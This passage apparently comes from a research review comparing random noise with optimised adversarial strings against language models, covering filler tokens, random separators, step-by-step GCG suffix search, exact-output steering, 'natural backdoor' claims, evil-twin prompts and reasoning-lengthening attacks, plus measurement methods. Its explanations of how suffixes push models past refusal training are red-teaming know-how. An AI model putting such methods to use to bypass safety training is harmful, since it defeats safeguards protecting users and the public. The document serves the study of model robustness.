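Shi and colleagues explain the effect through the first layer of the network. The weights that a token gives to other tokens in attention must add up to one, so any weight on the slashes reduces the weight on the real text. Because the slashes are identical, they also contribute nearly identical vectors, which push the result in a nearly constant direction. The new attention output is therefore roughly

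new output = λ × old output + b

where λ is the share of attention left for the real text and b is the push from the slashes. The result goes on to the layer's multilayer perceptron, a block that processes each token separately and passes its values through an activation function. Shi and colleagues derive that both the scaling by λ and the push b make the inputs to this function more spread out, within certain limits on their size. Fewer of the resulting values, called activations, then lie close to zero. They found that digits, operators and conjunctions had the most near-zero activations in MATH-500, and suggest that the spread strengthens these tokens, which matter for reasoning.

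To test the explanation, Shi and colleagues left out the slashes and directly pushed near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero. On MATH-500, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.0% to 45.8%, compared with 44.9% with slashes. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 72.4% to 73.4% with the direct change and to 75.0% with slashes. This supports the idea that shifting activations can help without any string. But they used different settings for each model and problem set, and their list of settings has blanks wherever performance didn't improve. That suggests they chose the settings by the results, which would inflate the gains.

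The explanation also doesn't cover why the choice of character matters. Shi and colleagues compared slashes with question marks at various lengths and reported the best length for each. Even at their best length, question marks lowered MATH-500 scores on three of the six models, including a drop from 63.6% to 58.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The researchers say they don't know why different tokens have different effects.

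The filler's position mattered even more. One model scored 72.4% on MATH-500 without filler and 75.0% with filler between the system prompt and the question. Its score fell to 69.6% with the filler at the beginning and to 51.2% with the filler at a random place. With the filler at the end, the model repeated it and solved none of the problems. Performance also dropped sharply when the row of filler became too long.

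Given these findings, much of the gain probably depends on finding a good combination of character, length and position. The measurements also varied too much to establish gains this small. In the main comparison, Llama 3.1 8B had a clean MATH-500 score of 41.8%, and the slashes added 0.3 points. Its clean score was 43.0% in another comparison and 35.4% in a third.

Shi and colleagues used a repeated character as filler, not a random string. Their explanation relies on the repetition, since varied tokens would push the attention output in many directions at once. They found that 55 copies of the word "he" also helped, but that a random sentence could do harm. The result gives no reason to expect a random string to help.

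### One random string and the best of 160

In *Strings from the Library of Babel*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used strings drawn at random from the vocabulary as separators in nine text classification tasks. A separator is the text between an input and the answer the model should supply. In a prompt that asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the usual separator is "Answer:", which Lu and colleagues replaced with strings such as "!@#?&".

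For each task and model, they drew 160 random strings, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and tested the best one on separate examples. They also tested a single random string without selection, which separates the effect of the noise from the effect of choosing the best string. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the nine tasks.

| Model | "Answer:" | One random string | Best of 160 random strings |
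|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.5 | 46.9 | 62.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.3 | 45.1 | 61.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.4 | 60.8 | 75.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.8 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 65.0 | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 |

A single random string did worse than "Answer:" on every model, by 4.7 points on average. The best of 160 random strings did better than "Answer:" on every model, by 5.9 points on average. The gain therefore came from picking strings by their score, so the winners are strictly speaking optimised strings, though found by a very simple search.

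The winning strings kept their advantage on examples that weren't used to select them, so random strings evidently differ in how well they work for a given model and task. 64 examples are enough to find a good one.

Lu and colleagues also report that a random separator has on average a 40% chance of beating "Answer:". This figure comes from one task, sorting news items by topic, and averages over three ways of generating separators, two of which use a language model. For strings drawn directly from the vocabulary, the chance ranged from 21% on Llama 2 Chat to 71% on GPT-2 XL. "Answer:" is a poor separator for GPT-2 XL on this task, scoring 50.6% compared with 57.9% for the average random string. Beating a weak separator doesn't show that noise helps, and the experiment didn't test prompts without a separator.

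They repeated the comparison on GSM8K with Mistral 7B. The well-known phrase "Let's think step by step" scored 38.3%, and random strings averaged 37.8%. The best of up to 160 random strings scored 47.3%, but this gain is less certain than those in classification. Every score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that they tested on only 64 problems, and it is unclear from the description whether they used the same problems to choose the best string and to test it. If they did, luck alone could make the best of 160 strings score this far above the average.

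The best strings usually worked well on only one task. For GPT-2 XL, the best string on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, was "cancell BlakesteamappsGr". It scored 85.9% on SST-2 but 43.8% on MR, another set of film reviews with the same labels, where guessing would score about 50%. Strings transferred better when only the worked example in the prompt changed. On the news task, the best strings averaged between 71.6% and 73.4% across five examples, although one string fell from about 80% to 53.2% with an unfavourable example.

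### How large, how general and how predictable

Noise beside an intact question changed the strongest models' scores by a few points at most in these experiments. *Brittlebench* gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, only five characters of padding at each end. None of these studies tested a commercial model with hundreds of random tokens next to a question, so the results don't rule out a larger effect from a longer string. Noise inside the question does more damage, and enough of it can bring a capable model's score close to zero. This is broadband interference, but it works by making the question hard to read and doesn't require a special string.

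An average can hide how many answers change. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of the versions of question i that the model answers correctly. Then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when answers to the same question flip between right and wrong as its form changes. A model can average 50% with either term at zero. The second term is zero if the model always gets the same half of the questions right and the rest wrong, and the first is zero if the model gets every question right in half of the versions.

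The second term made up roughly half of the total for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of the changes, because the term also includes any resampling variation. The changes included paraphrases and added personas as well as noise. Even so, whether a model answers a particular question correctly depends on the question's wording and layout far more than a difference of a few points in the average would suggest.

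On the two large open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested at several noise levels, scores fell steadily as typing errors increased, while padding had an irregular effect. One model's results do not reliably predict another's. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes to the same questions for Qwen3-8B, the loss reached about 45% for some pairs and depended on which change came first. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

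None of the four studies shows a random string producing an output chosen in advance. They didn't test for this, since they all measured whether answers were correct. The closest thing to control in their results is copying, as when models repeated a row of slashes or reproduced split words in their code. A person could predict these outputs, but only because they were already in the prompt.

The classification results suggest that random strings may also push a model toward one label. On a task with two labels, five different random strings gave GPT-2 XL exactly the same accuracy, 42.2%, as would happen if each string made the model give the same label to every sentence. If so, someone who wanted that label could find a suitable string after a few draws. However, getting one of two labels is far easier than getting the model to produce a chosen sentence.

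## Experiments with strings optimised for a chosen output

Researchers who test targeted steering choose an output and then search for a string that produces it. Most of them use Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which builds on earlier methods for fooling text classifiers.

### From HotFlip to GCG

HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes a sentiment classifier mislabel a text by changing single tokens. As Melamed, McCabe and colleagues explain in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), HotFlip picks a token and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would lower the attacker's loss the most. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for universal triggers, short strings meant to have the same effect on many inputs. In 2020, Shin and colleagues introduced AutoPrompt, which adds a few random tokens to a prompt and improves them one position at a time. It runs the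 model on several replacements that the gradient ranks highly, rather than relying on the gradient to find the single best one.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which Kolter presented in his talk, introduced GCG, a seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt fixes in advance which position to change in each round, while GCG draws candidate replacements from all positions and keeps the one that tests best.

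Let x be everything the model reads, including the string and the chat template, and let y₁ … y_H be the tokens of the target. The loss is

L(x) = −log P(y₁ … y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target. Once the loss falls below about 0.69 (with natural logarithms), the whole target has a probability above one half. Each of its tokens is then more likely than all the alternatives combined, so greedy decoding must produce the target. Greedy decoding can also produce it at a higher loss, as long as each target token is more likely than any other single token at that position.

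Each round of GCG starts with one backward pass, which scores every vocabulary entry at every position in the string. The search keeps the 256 most promising replacements for each position, or 5,120 for a 20-token string. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting string to get the actual loss, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds, so each search tested 256,000 strings. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 replaces the current string even if its loss is slightly higher.

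Here is one round with invented numbers. The user asks about the weather in Oslo, the string is "! !" and the target is "Buy turnips". The model gives "Buy" a probability of 0.001 and "turnips" a probability of 0.02 after "Buy", so the target has a probability of 0.00002 and a loss of 10.82. The top replacements by gradient are "farm" and "}}" for the first position, and "list" and "soup" for the second. The search samples three of these four replacements and tests them.

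| New string | Loss predicted by the gradient | P("Buy") | P("turnips" after "Buy") | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| farm ! | 7.82 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 9.03 |
| }} ! | 8.72 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 11.51 |
| ! soup | 9.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 7.60 |

GCG keeps "! soup", although the gradient ranked it last of the three. The gradient also predicted an improvement from "}}", which raised the loss. The target is 25 times as likely as before, but the model would still talk about the weather. The next round starts from "! soup" with new gradients, because the best token for the first position may have changed.

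### Exact sentences and agreement

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning a LLaMA model on conversations people had shared. The table gives success rates in per cent for strings of 20 tokens. AutoPrompt ran for the same number of rounds as GCG and tested as many strings per round.

| Goal | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
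|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact harmful sentence | Vicuna | 25 | 88 |
| Produce an exact harmful sentence | LLaMA-2 | 3 | 57 |
| Comply with one harmful request | Vicuna | 95 | 99 |
| Comply with one harmful request | LLaMA-2 | 45 | 56 |
| Comply with 100 new requests, one string for all | Vicuna | 98 | 98 |
| Comply with 100 new requests, one string for all | LLaMA-2 | 35 | 84 |

To test for exact sentences, Zou and colleagues used 100 targets from a collection that averages 16 tokens per target. The string made up the entire user message, so nothing else in the message could point the model to the target. GCG's success rate for LLaMA-2 is 57% in the paper's table but 55% in one passage of the text. AutoPrompt rarely succeeded, so GCG's search of all positions at once evidently matters a great deal for this goal.

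For the other goals, the string has less to do because it follows a readable request that already specifies the content. It only has to get the model to comply rather than refuse, so the search looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. They included the restatement in the target because a string that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" could produce an opening word of agreement without getting the request answered.

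"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (Zou et al., 2023) used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search to find one string that works on many requests. The search minimised the summed losses for 25 requests, adding a new request only when the string worked on the earlier ones. On LLaMA-2, this string worked on 84% of new requests, while a separate search for each request succeeded only 56% of the time. Unless the two sets of requests differed greatly in difficulty, working strings must have existed for many of the requests on which the separate searches failed, so a failed GCG search is weak evidence that no working string exists.

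### Eight hundred target sentences

Cherepanova and Zou tested whether GCG could also find strings that make a model output ordinary sentences. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna 1.3, all from 2023. For each of their 800 target sentences, the search started from 20 exclamation marks and tried 256 candidates in each of 1,000 rounds, or 256,000 strings in total. The string was the whole user message, and the system prompt was empty. Searching for 200 targets on one model took about 100 hours on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, or half an hour per sentence.

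The table gives the percentage of targets for which the search found a working string.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Company emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66 | 40 | 35 | 81 |
| Vicuna-13B | 71 | 44 | 35 | 77 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 40 | 29 | 20 | 55 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30 | 13 | 13 | 42 |

A string counted as successful if the output contained the target word for word, even if the model then kept writing. In one near miss, the target was about an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza, and Vicuna produced nearly the same sentence about a different Russian band. Near misses were fairly rare. When Cherepanova and Zou also accepted outputs with a very similar meaning, the range of success rates rose only from 13–81% to 14–84%.

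All four models were easiest to steer towards toxic sentences, although their developers had trained them to avoid such text. Cherepanova and Zou take this as a sign that safety training does not cover inputs so unlike ordinary language. But the toxic sentences may also have been easier targets for other reasons. They were among the targets with the lowest average perplexity, and Cherepanova and Zou did not match the four groups of target sentences for length.

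Longer targets were much harder to produce. For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%. If each token failed independently, a 91% success rate at 10 tokens would imply about 79% at 25, so something else must make long targets harder. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few tokens, after which the model increasingly continues its own text. A shortage of strings is an unlikely cause, since by the counting bound there are enough 20-token strings for every plausible sentence of this length.

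Lengthening the strings from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on LLaMA-2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. This shows that the model could produce many of the sentences that the 20-token strings had failed to elicit.

When the targets were random token sequences, the success rate fell below 3%. The optimised strings therefore steered the model mostly towards text that already had relatively high probability under the model. Among the four groups of sentences, those with lower average perplexity had higher success rates, but Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend across individual sentences.

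A version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books was harder to steer towards sentences about them. The search succeeded for 36% of 60 target sentences, compared with 66% on the original model. These successes don't prove that the forgotten knowledge survived, because a string can also make a model state something that isn't in the books, such as the target sentence that gives Hermione a white cat named Snowy.

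Instead of searching for an optimised string, one can ask the model to repeat the target sentence. On the Vicuna models, this plain request generally made the target more likely than the optimised strings did. On LLaMA-2, the optimised strings did better, with an average loss per token of 0.60 for Wikipedia sentences on the 7B model, compared with 1.9 for the plain request. The plain request may have done worse there because LLaMA-2 put a polite phrase before the repetition, which would make the target unlikely as the opening of the reply.

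### Traces of meaning

The optimised strings looked like noise to people and were about as improbable under the model as random tokens, with an average log-perplexity of 11.73 in Cherepanova and Zou's measurements. However, the strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", although none of the target sentences did, and those for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search had apparently found tokens that the model associates with the source of the text.

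On average, about two of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in its target. The number of shared tokens did not significantly predict success, so copying words from the target isn't enough. The count also leaves out near matches. For example, the search found a string that made LLaMA-2 produce the exact headline "Manchester Airport building remains closed after crack appeared in wall at gate". The string contained "Airport building", "Liverpool Gazette", "crackearance" and "Wall At Gate". A person who saw only the string could guess much of the headline's subject, but not its exact wording.

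Cherepanova and Zou also estimated how unpredictable each token is, given the one before it. The optimised strings scored 13.08, between random strings at 13.35 and natural prompts at 12.06. The recurring words are better evidence of structure, because the difference from random strings is small and 800 strings of 20 tokens contain too few repeated pairs for a good estimate.

AutoPrompt produced similar strings but succeeded less often, with 15% on LLaMA-2-7B for Wikipedia sentences compared with GCG's 40%.

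### How easily the strings break

Cherepanova and Zou tested how robust the successful strings were by removing, replacing or reordering some of their tokens, with five random variations of each change. Removing or replacing one token stopped over 70% of the strings from working, and changing two or more stopped over 90%. Reordering at least four tokens stopped over 95%, and deleting all punctuation stopped 97%.

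The paper gives two figures for the first result. In the section that describes the test, removing one token broke over 70% of the strings that had worked. The list of contributions instead gives a success rate below 20% after the removal. The two figures agree if this rate covers all targets, including those for which the search never found a string, since Vicuna-7B reached 55.5% of all targets and 30% of that is about 17%. If the rate covers only strings that had worked before, it would mean that more than 80% of them broke. The figure of over 70% is the more cautious one.

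A broken string may still have some influence on the output, because the test required the exact target and counted a sentence with one wrong word as a failure. Anyone relying on such a string for an exact output would still have to copy it perfectly.

### Searching without gradients

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, used a much simpler search to test how hard such strings are to find. Their method goes through the string one position at a time, in order. At each position it draws five random tokens from the vocabulary, runs the model with each, and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. The method needs the model's probabilities for the target but no gradients.

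The targets were the openings of harmful replies to 50 requests, but the model was not shown the requests. The string had to supply the subject as well as get past the refusal training, which is probably why it had to be long. Rando and Vaiter tried lengths from 10 to 200 tokens and settled on 100. Each search could test up to 100,000 strings, enough to visit every position 200 times.

All four target models had about seven billion parameters. The newest, Qwen 2.5, came out in 2024, so the results provide little evidence about current commercial systems.

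| Model | Released | Success rate | Average number of strings tested | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 52% | 49,182 | 34,573 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 2023 | 62% | 33,536 | 33,548 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 64% | 38,229 | 32,729 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 90% | 18,272 | 28,374 |

The large standard deviations show that some targets were far easier than others. The averages appear to cover only successful searches, so they understate how many tests a search typically needs. Rando and Vaiter note that a similar random search needs far fewer tests when it can add its string to a readable request inside a well-designed prompt.

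Rando and Vaiter's success rates show how often a search came across at least one working string, not how often its final string worked. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored the target model's replies throughout each search from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and for coherence with the target. Rando and Vaiter counted a search as a success if its best reply scored 10 on both. This gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly gave full marks to one reply in a thousand, independently each time, a search with 1,000 different replies would have a 63% chance of a false success.

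Rando and Vaiter also report that changing single tokens hardly affected the loss, but they plotted the loss only for the best of the five replacements in each round, so this need not contradict the fragility that Cherepanova and Zou found. Suppose that a random replacement ruins a string 70% of the time. All five would do so only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% of the time, so the best of five would look harmless in 83% of rounds. A string of 100 tokens may well depend less on each token than a string of 20, but testing this would require the results for all replacements.

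### Are these strings "natural backdoors"?

Rando and Vaiter call their strings natural backdoors. A backdoor is normally a planted trigger, but they argue that these strings emerged from ordinary training. Their evidence is that a simple search finds the strings and that the models assign them very low probabilities.

A string's low probability isn't evidence of where its effect came from. Rando and Vaiter compared their strings with normal conversations, but Cherepanova and Zou found that random strings are just as improbable as optimised ones. The success of the search isn't evidence of a backdoor either. GCG also found strings that produce sentences about wasps and Manchester Airport, and it would be odd to say that training had left a separate backdoor for each.

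An experimenter could test whether training created the effect by running the same search on a model before and after safety training, or on a network with random weights. Rando and Vaiter made neither comparison. Jiang and Haghtalab proved from the architecture that transformer blocks can produce any output from some input vectors. This suggests that unusual inputs with chosen effects needn't be a product of training, although the proof doesn't cover typed tokens.

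A simpler explanation for at least some of the strings is that the search may have partly rebuilt the missing request out of keywords. Several of the printed examples contain words, in more than one language, related to the subject of the target. Rando and Vaiter also suggest that some strings act as a prompt template. The term "optimised string" describes what they found without implying why it works.

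### Evil twins of ordinary prompts

A string can also imitate the overall effect of a readable prompt, without aiming at one exact sentence. Melamed and colleagues call such a string an evil twin. To measure how well a string p imitates a prompt p*, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of replies:

d(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

The average is over replies d that the model writes in response to p*. The divergence is zero only if every reply is equally likely under both prompts. Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 replies to p* and searched for the string that made those replies most likely. This is equivalent to minimising the estimated divergence, because the term for p* doesn't depend on the string.

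One experiment used GCG on 100 instructions with Vicuna-7B 1.5, a model from 2023. Some searches began with arbitrary tokens, and others with a readable prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the 100 replies. The strings that began as GPT-4's guess came closer to the original than the guess itself for 92% of the instructions, compared with 54% for the strings that began as arbitrary tokens.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process.", the optimised string was "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical reply to the original prompt was about 80 times less likely under the string and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's guess. These factors are for whole replies, so small differences at each token compound. The search also had an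 advantage because GPT-4 could not adjust its guess to Vicuna's probabilities.

The twin contains "of stars", and others keep phrases such as "aerate soil", but the odd fragments around these phrases matter too. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text, the replies generally changed more for the twins than for the original prompts. This agrees with the fragility of Cherepanova and Zou's strings, although the measure here is graded.

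Shuffling tokens changed the replies less for the twins than for natural prompts in the Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, but more in Mistral 7B. There was no clear difference in Vicuna. All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable by penalising unlikely text or by removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens from the search, but neither change brought the twins closer to the originals.

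Evil twins are a case of targeted steering, because the readable prompt that each one imitates fixes the kind of reply in advance. For the same reason, they don't show that gibberish can get a model to do anything that a readable prompt can't. Many also work to some extent on models other than the one they were optimised on.

### Making a model reason for longer

An attacker may want to make a model run for longer without choosing what it writes. In *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, Si, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised 10-token suffixes to lengthen the reasoning that some models write before they answer. They attacked two small models from January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

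The search again used GCG, but with a three-part loss. The first part raises the probability of a long sample answer of up to 3,000 tokens. It counts only the 1% of tokens that depend most on the prompt, since a model can predict words such as "the" without the prompt. The second raises the probability of words that often start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The third lowers the probability of the tokens that end the reasoning or the reply. On GSM8K with the Llama model, optimising with the first part alone produced an average of 1,100 tokens of reasoning, and optimising with all three produced 1,914.

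Si and colleagues compared the suffixes with 10 random tokens and with the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives." The sentence comes from CatAttack, a method by Rajeev and colleagues (2025) that adds irrelevant but readable text to a problem. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens under greedy decoding, with accuracy in brackets, for 50 problems from each of two mathematics sets.

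| Model and problems | Nothing added | Random tokens | Cat sentence | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 574 (70%) | 496 (76%) | 668 (72%) | 1,914 (92%) |
| Llama 8B, ORCA | 344 (82%) | 338 (78%) | 499 (82%) | 1,575 (80%) |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 169 (82%) | 167 (78%) | 237 (84%) | 1,531 (88%) |
| Qwen 7B, ORCA | 379 (86%) | 532 (82%) | 531 (84%) | 1,459 (88%) |

The optimised suffixes made the reasoning three to nine times as long. The final answers became shorter, so the whole output grew by less, to about 2.5 to 3.6 times its original length. On GSM8K, the Llama model's energy use rose from 4,712 to 12,827 joules per problem, and the time from 22 to 55 seconds. Random tokens lengthened the reasoning noticeably in only one of the four cases, so the effect can't be due simply to adding 10 tokens.

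The attack is better described as targeted steering of length than as broadband interference, because Si and colleagues chose longer reasoning as the goal in advance and accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. With only 50 problems, each one is worth two percentage points, so most of the differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. The rise from 70% to 92% is larger and may reflect a real benefit of longer reasoning. Si and colleagues ran the search separately for each problem, so the results don't show that one fixed suffix would slow a model down on any question.

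Rajeev and colleagues designed CatAttack to cause wrong answers, but in Si and colleagues' tests the cat sentence changed accuracy by no more than three points, under both greedy decoding and random sampling. These tests were small and covered only one sentence and two small models, so they don't refute the original claim. The sentence did lengthen the reasoning in every case, though on the ORCA problems random tokens had the same effect on Qwen.

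*OverThink* (2025) describes another way to slow models down, by placing a decoy problem in material they retrieve while answering. The tests included newer commercial models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. The decoys are meaningful tasks that take work to solve, so their effect is not evidence that gibberish would slow these models down.

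## Measuring whether a string steers a model or only disturbs it

When an optimised string gets the wanted output, the optimisation may be only part of the reason. Any extra tokens change the input, and the model might have given the same output with nothing added. A matched random baseline helps to separate these possibilities. The experimenter puts random strings of the same length in the same position, applies the same rule for success, and reports the number of random tries.

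### One random suffix against a search

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, added suffixes to harmful requests from two public test sets, 320 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. For the baseline, they gave each request one random suffix, drawing every token uniformly from the vocabulary and not testing the suffix beforehand. For comparison, they ran GCG for 25 rounds, starting from ten exclamation marks and optimizing the suffix to make the model open its reply with a short phrase signaling agreement. They also ran their own GCG variant, which saves computation by estimating the gradient from the model's internal state. The table gives the percentage of requests on which an automated judge counted the attack as a success.

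| Model and requests | Random suffix, one try | GCG | GCG with estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 8.1 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9 | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, GCG succeeded at least twice as often as random suffixes, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. On Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, GCG's success rate on HarmBench was only 5.0%, and Ciosek and colleagues report that random suffixes did substantially worse. A longer search might still succeed more often on Qwen3, such as the 500 rounds of GCG that Zou and colleagues ran.

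The random suffixes' few successes probably had nothing to do with the suffixes. For another experiment in the same paper, Ciosek and colleagues excluded the HarmBench requests that the model complied with even without a suffix. Of the 320 requests, this removed 40 (12.5%) for Llama 2 and 26 (8.1%) for Qwen2.5. Both rates are higher than those with a random suffix. Compared with these no-suffix rates, GCG raised compliance by 41 percentage points on Qwen2.5 but by less than five on Llama 2. The two experiments may have differed in how the models sampled their replies or how the judge scored them, so the gain on Llama 2 is too small to rely on. Testing the models without a suffix in the same experiment as GCG would have given a firmer answer.

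GCG also tested many strings per request, while the baseline had one attempt, so the baseline can't show how much GCG gains from its gradients and how much from testing more strings. Ciosek and colleagues say they wanted to know only whether an arbitrary suffix is enough.

### Hundreds of random strings against a search

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, or positive and negative film reviews. Their baseline, RandomToken, adds ten random tokens to a text that the model classifies correctly and checks whether the answer is now wrong. If it isn't, RandomToken draws ten new tokens and tries again, up to 1,280 times.

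On three of the six tasks, GCG ran for ten rounds of 128 candidates, so it tested 1,280 strings, as many as the random baseline. Howe and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. By that estimate, a full run of GCG used only about 2% more computation than a full run of random draws, which is too little to explain any advantage GCG shows on these tasks. On the other three tasks, GCG ran for two rounds and tested only 256 strings, so the baseline had five times as many attempts.

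For both attacks, the success rate rose smoothly with compute. A success rate for "random strings" therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the number of tries.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, ran the same two attacks on 100 texts per task, with up to 500 random strings per text and ten rounds of GCG. The table gives results, in per cent, for classifiers without special defences. The success rate is the share of all 100 texts that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

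| Model and task | Accuracy before the attack | Random strings, up to 500 tries | GCG, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 98 | 93 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, film reviews | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 97 | 73 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 99 | 55 | 96 |
| Pythia-1.4B, matching passwords | 92 | 92 | 92 |

On film reviews, random strings did almost as well as GCG against the two newer models, but on spam GCG did far better. In the password task, where the model has to classify two passwords as identical or different, both attacks apparently flipped every correct answer. Those inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens make up at least a third of what the model reads.

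The 93% figure is possible even if a random string rarely flips a film review. If each string had a 0.6% chance of flipping any given review, 500 tries per review would flip about 95% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly, which matches the result for Llama 3.1. Reviews surely differ in how easily they flip, so the true average chance per string may be higher, but it can't be worked out from the success rate after 500 tries. Each review had its own series of random strings, so no single string flipped 93 reviews.

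These classifiers could also give only two answers, so making the model wrong was the same as making it give a chosen answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how 500 random strings would do against a chatbot.

### Counting changed answers

The accuracy change is the accuracy with a string minus the accuracy without it. It is the natural measure of broadband interference if the questions cover many tasks, but it misses changes that cancel out.

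The answer-flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer with the string differs from the answer without it. Some of those answers would have changed without the string, so the experimenter also has to compare two clean runs. If D is the share of questions on which two runs disagree, then

excess flip rate = D(clean, string) − D(clean, clean)

The second term is the resampling variation.

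In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, run at a typical chat temperature, two runs without a random string disagree on 6% of the answers. A run with the string and a run without it disagree on 9%. The string therefore adds only three points of disagreement, but someone who skipped the second run without it would report that gibberish changed 9% of the answers. If we treat the two comparisons as independent, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about 2.3 points, so the string probably has a small effect. With 100 questions, the margin would be about seven points, too wide for the same percentages to show an effect.

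The excess flip rate can miss steering. Suppose the clean model answers "yes" to a question in 60% of runs, and adding a string raises that to 100%. Two clean runs give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but a clean run and a run with the string differ only 40% of the time. The excess flip rate is therefore −8 points, even though the string completely determines the answer. To detect this steering, the experimenter has to record which answers the model gives as well as how many change.

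### Shift, spread and chosen answers

Measuring Zhou and colleagues' perturbation-induced bias, the average push from noise, also requires more than one string. If a model is tested on the same questions with each of K random strings, the average shift is its mean accuracy across the strings minus its clean accuracy, and the spread is the standard deviation of those K accuracies. If the clean accuracy is 80%, three strings that result in accuracies of 74%, 75% and 76% have an average shift of −5 points and a spread of one point. Three that result in 60%, 75% and 90% have the same average shift but a spread of 15 points. The exact string hardly matters in the first case but matters a great deal in the second, where somebody who tests many strings might find one that helps.

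Part of the spread comes from resampling variation. Running each string several times makes it possible to subtract this part:

variance between strings ≈ variance of all single-run scores − variance between repeated runs of one string

If the result is close to zero, the strings are interchangeable and there is nothing to gain from picking one.

For targeted steering, the basic measure is the success rate minus the target's base rate. In the invented test, suppose somebody optimises a string to make the model answer "C". The model answers "C" on 24% of the questions without the string and 70% with it. The gain is 46 points, so at least 460 of the 1,000 answers changed, whereas the random string had an excess flip rate of three points. Reporting only the 70% would exaggerate the string's effect by about half.

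The distribution of answers shows that this string pushes the model toward "C", which accuracy alone would not reveal. If "C" is the right answer to 250 of the 1,000 questions, a model that answers "C" 700 times gets at least 450 wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 55%. Someone who recorded only accuracy would see a large drop and might conclude that the string had confused the model.

A shift towards one answer doesn't prove that a string steers the model, since ordinary noise can also cause one. Researchers should therefore measure the base rate of the target answer with random strings as well as in clean runs. They can also choose the target at random, or run a separate search for each of the four answer letters. If the method steers the model, the answer should change with the target. A method that can only produce "C" would fail for the other three letters.

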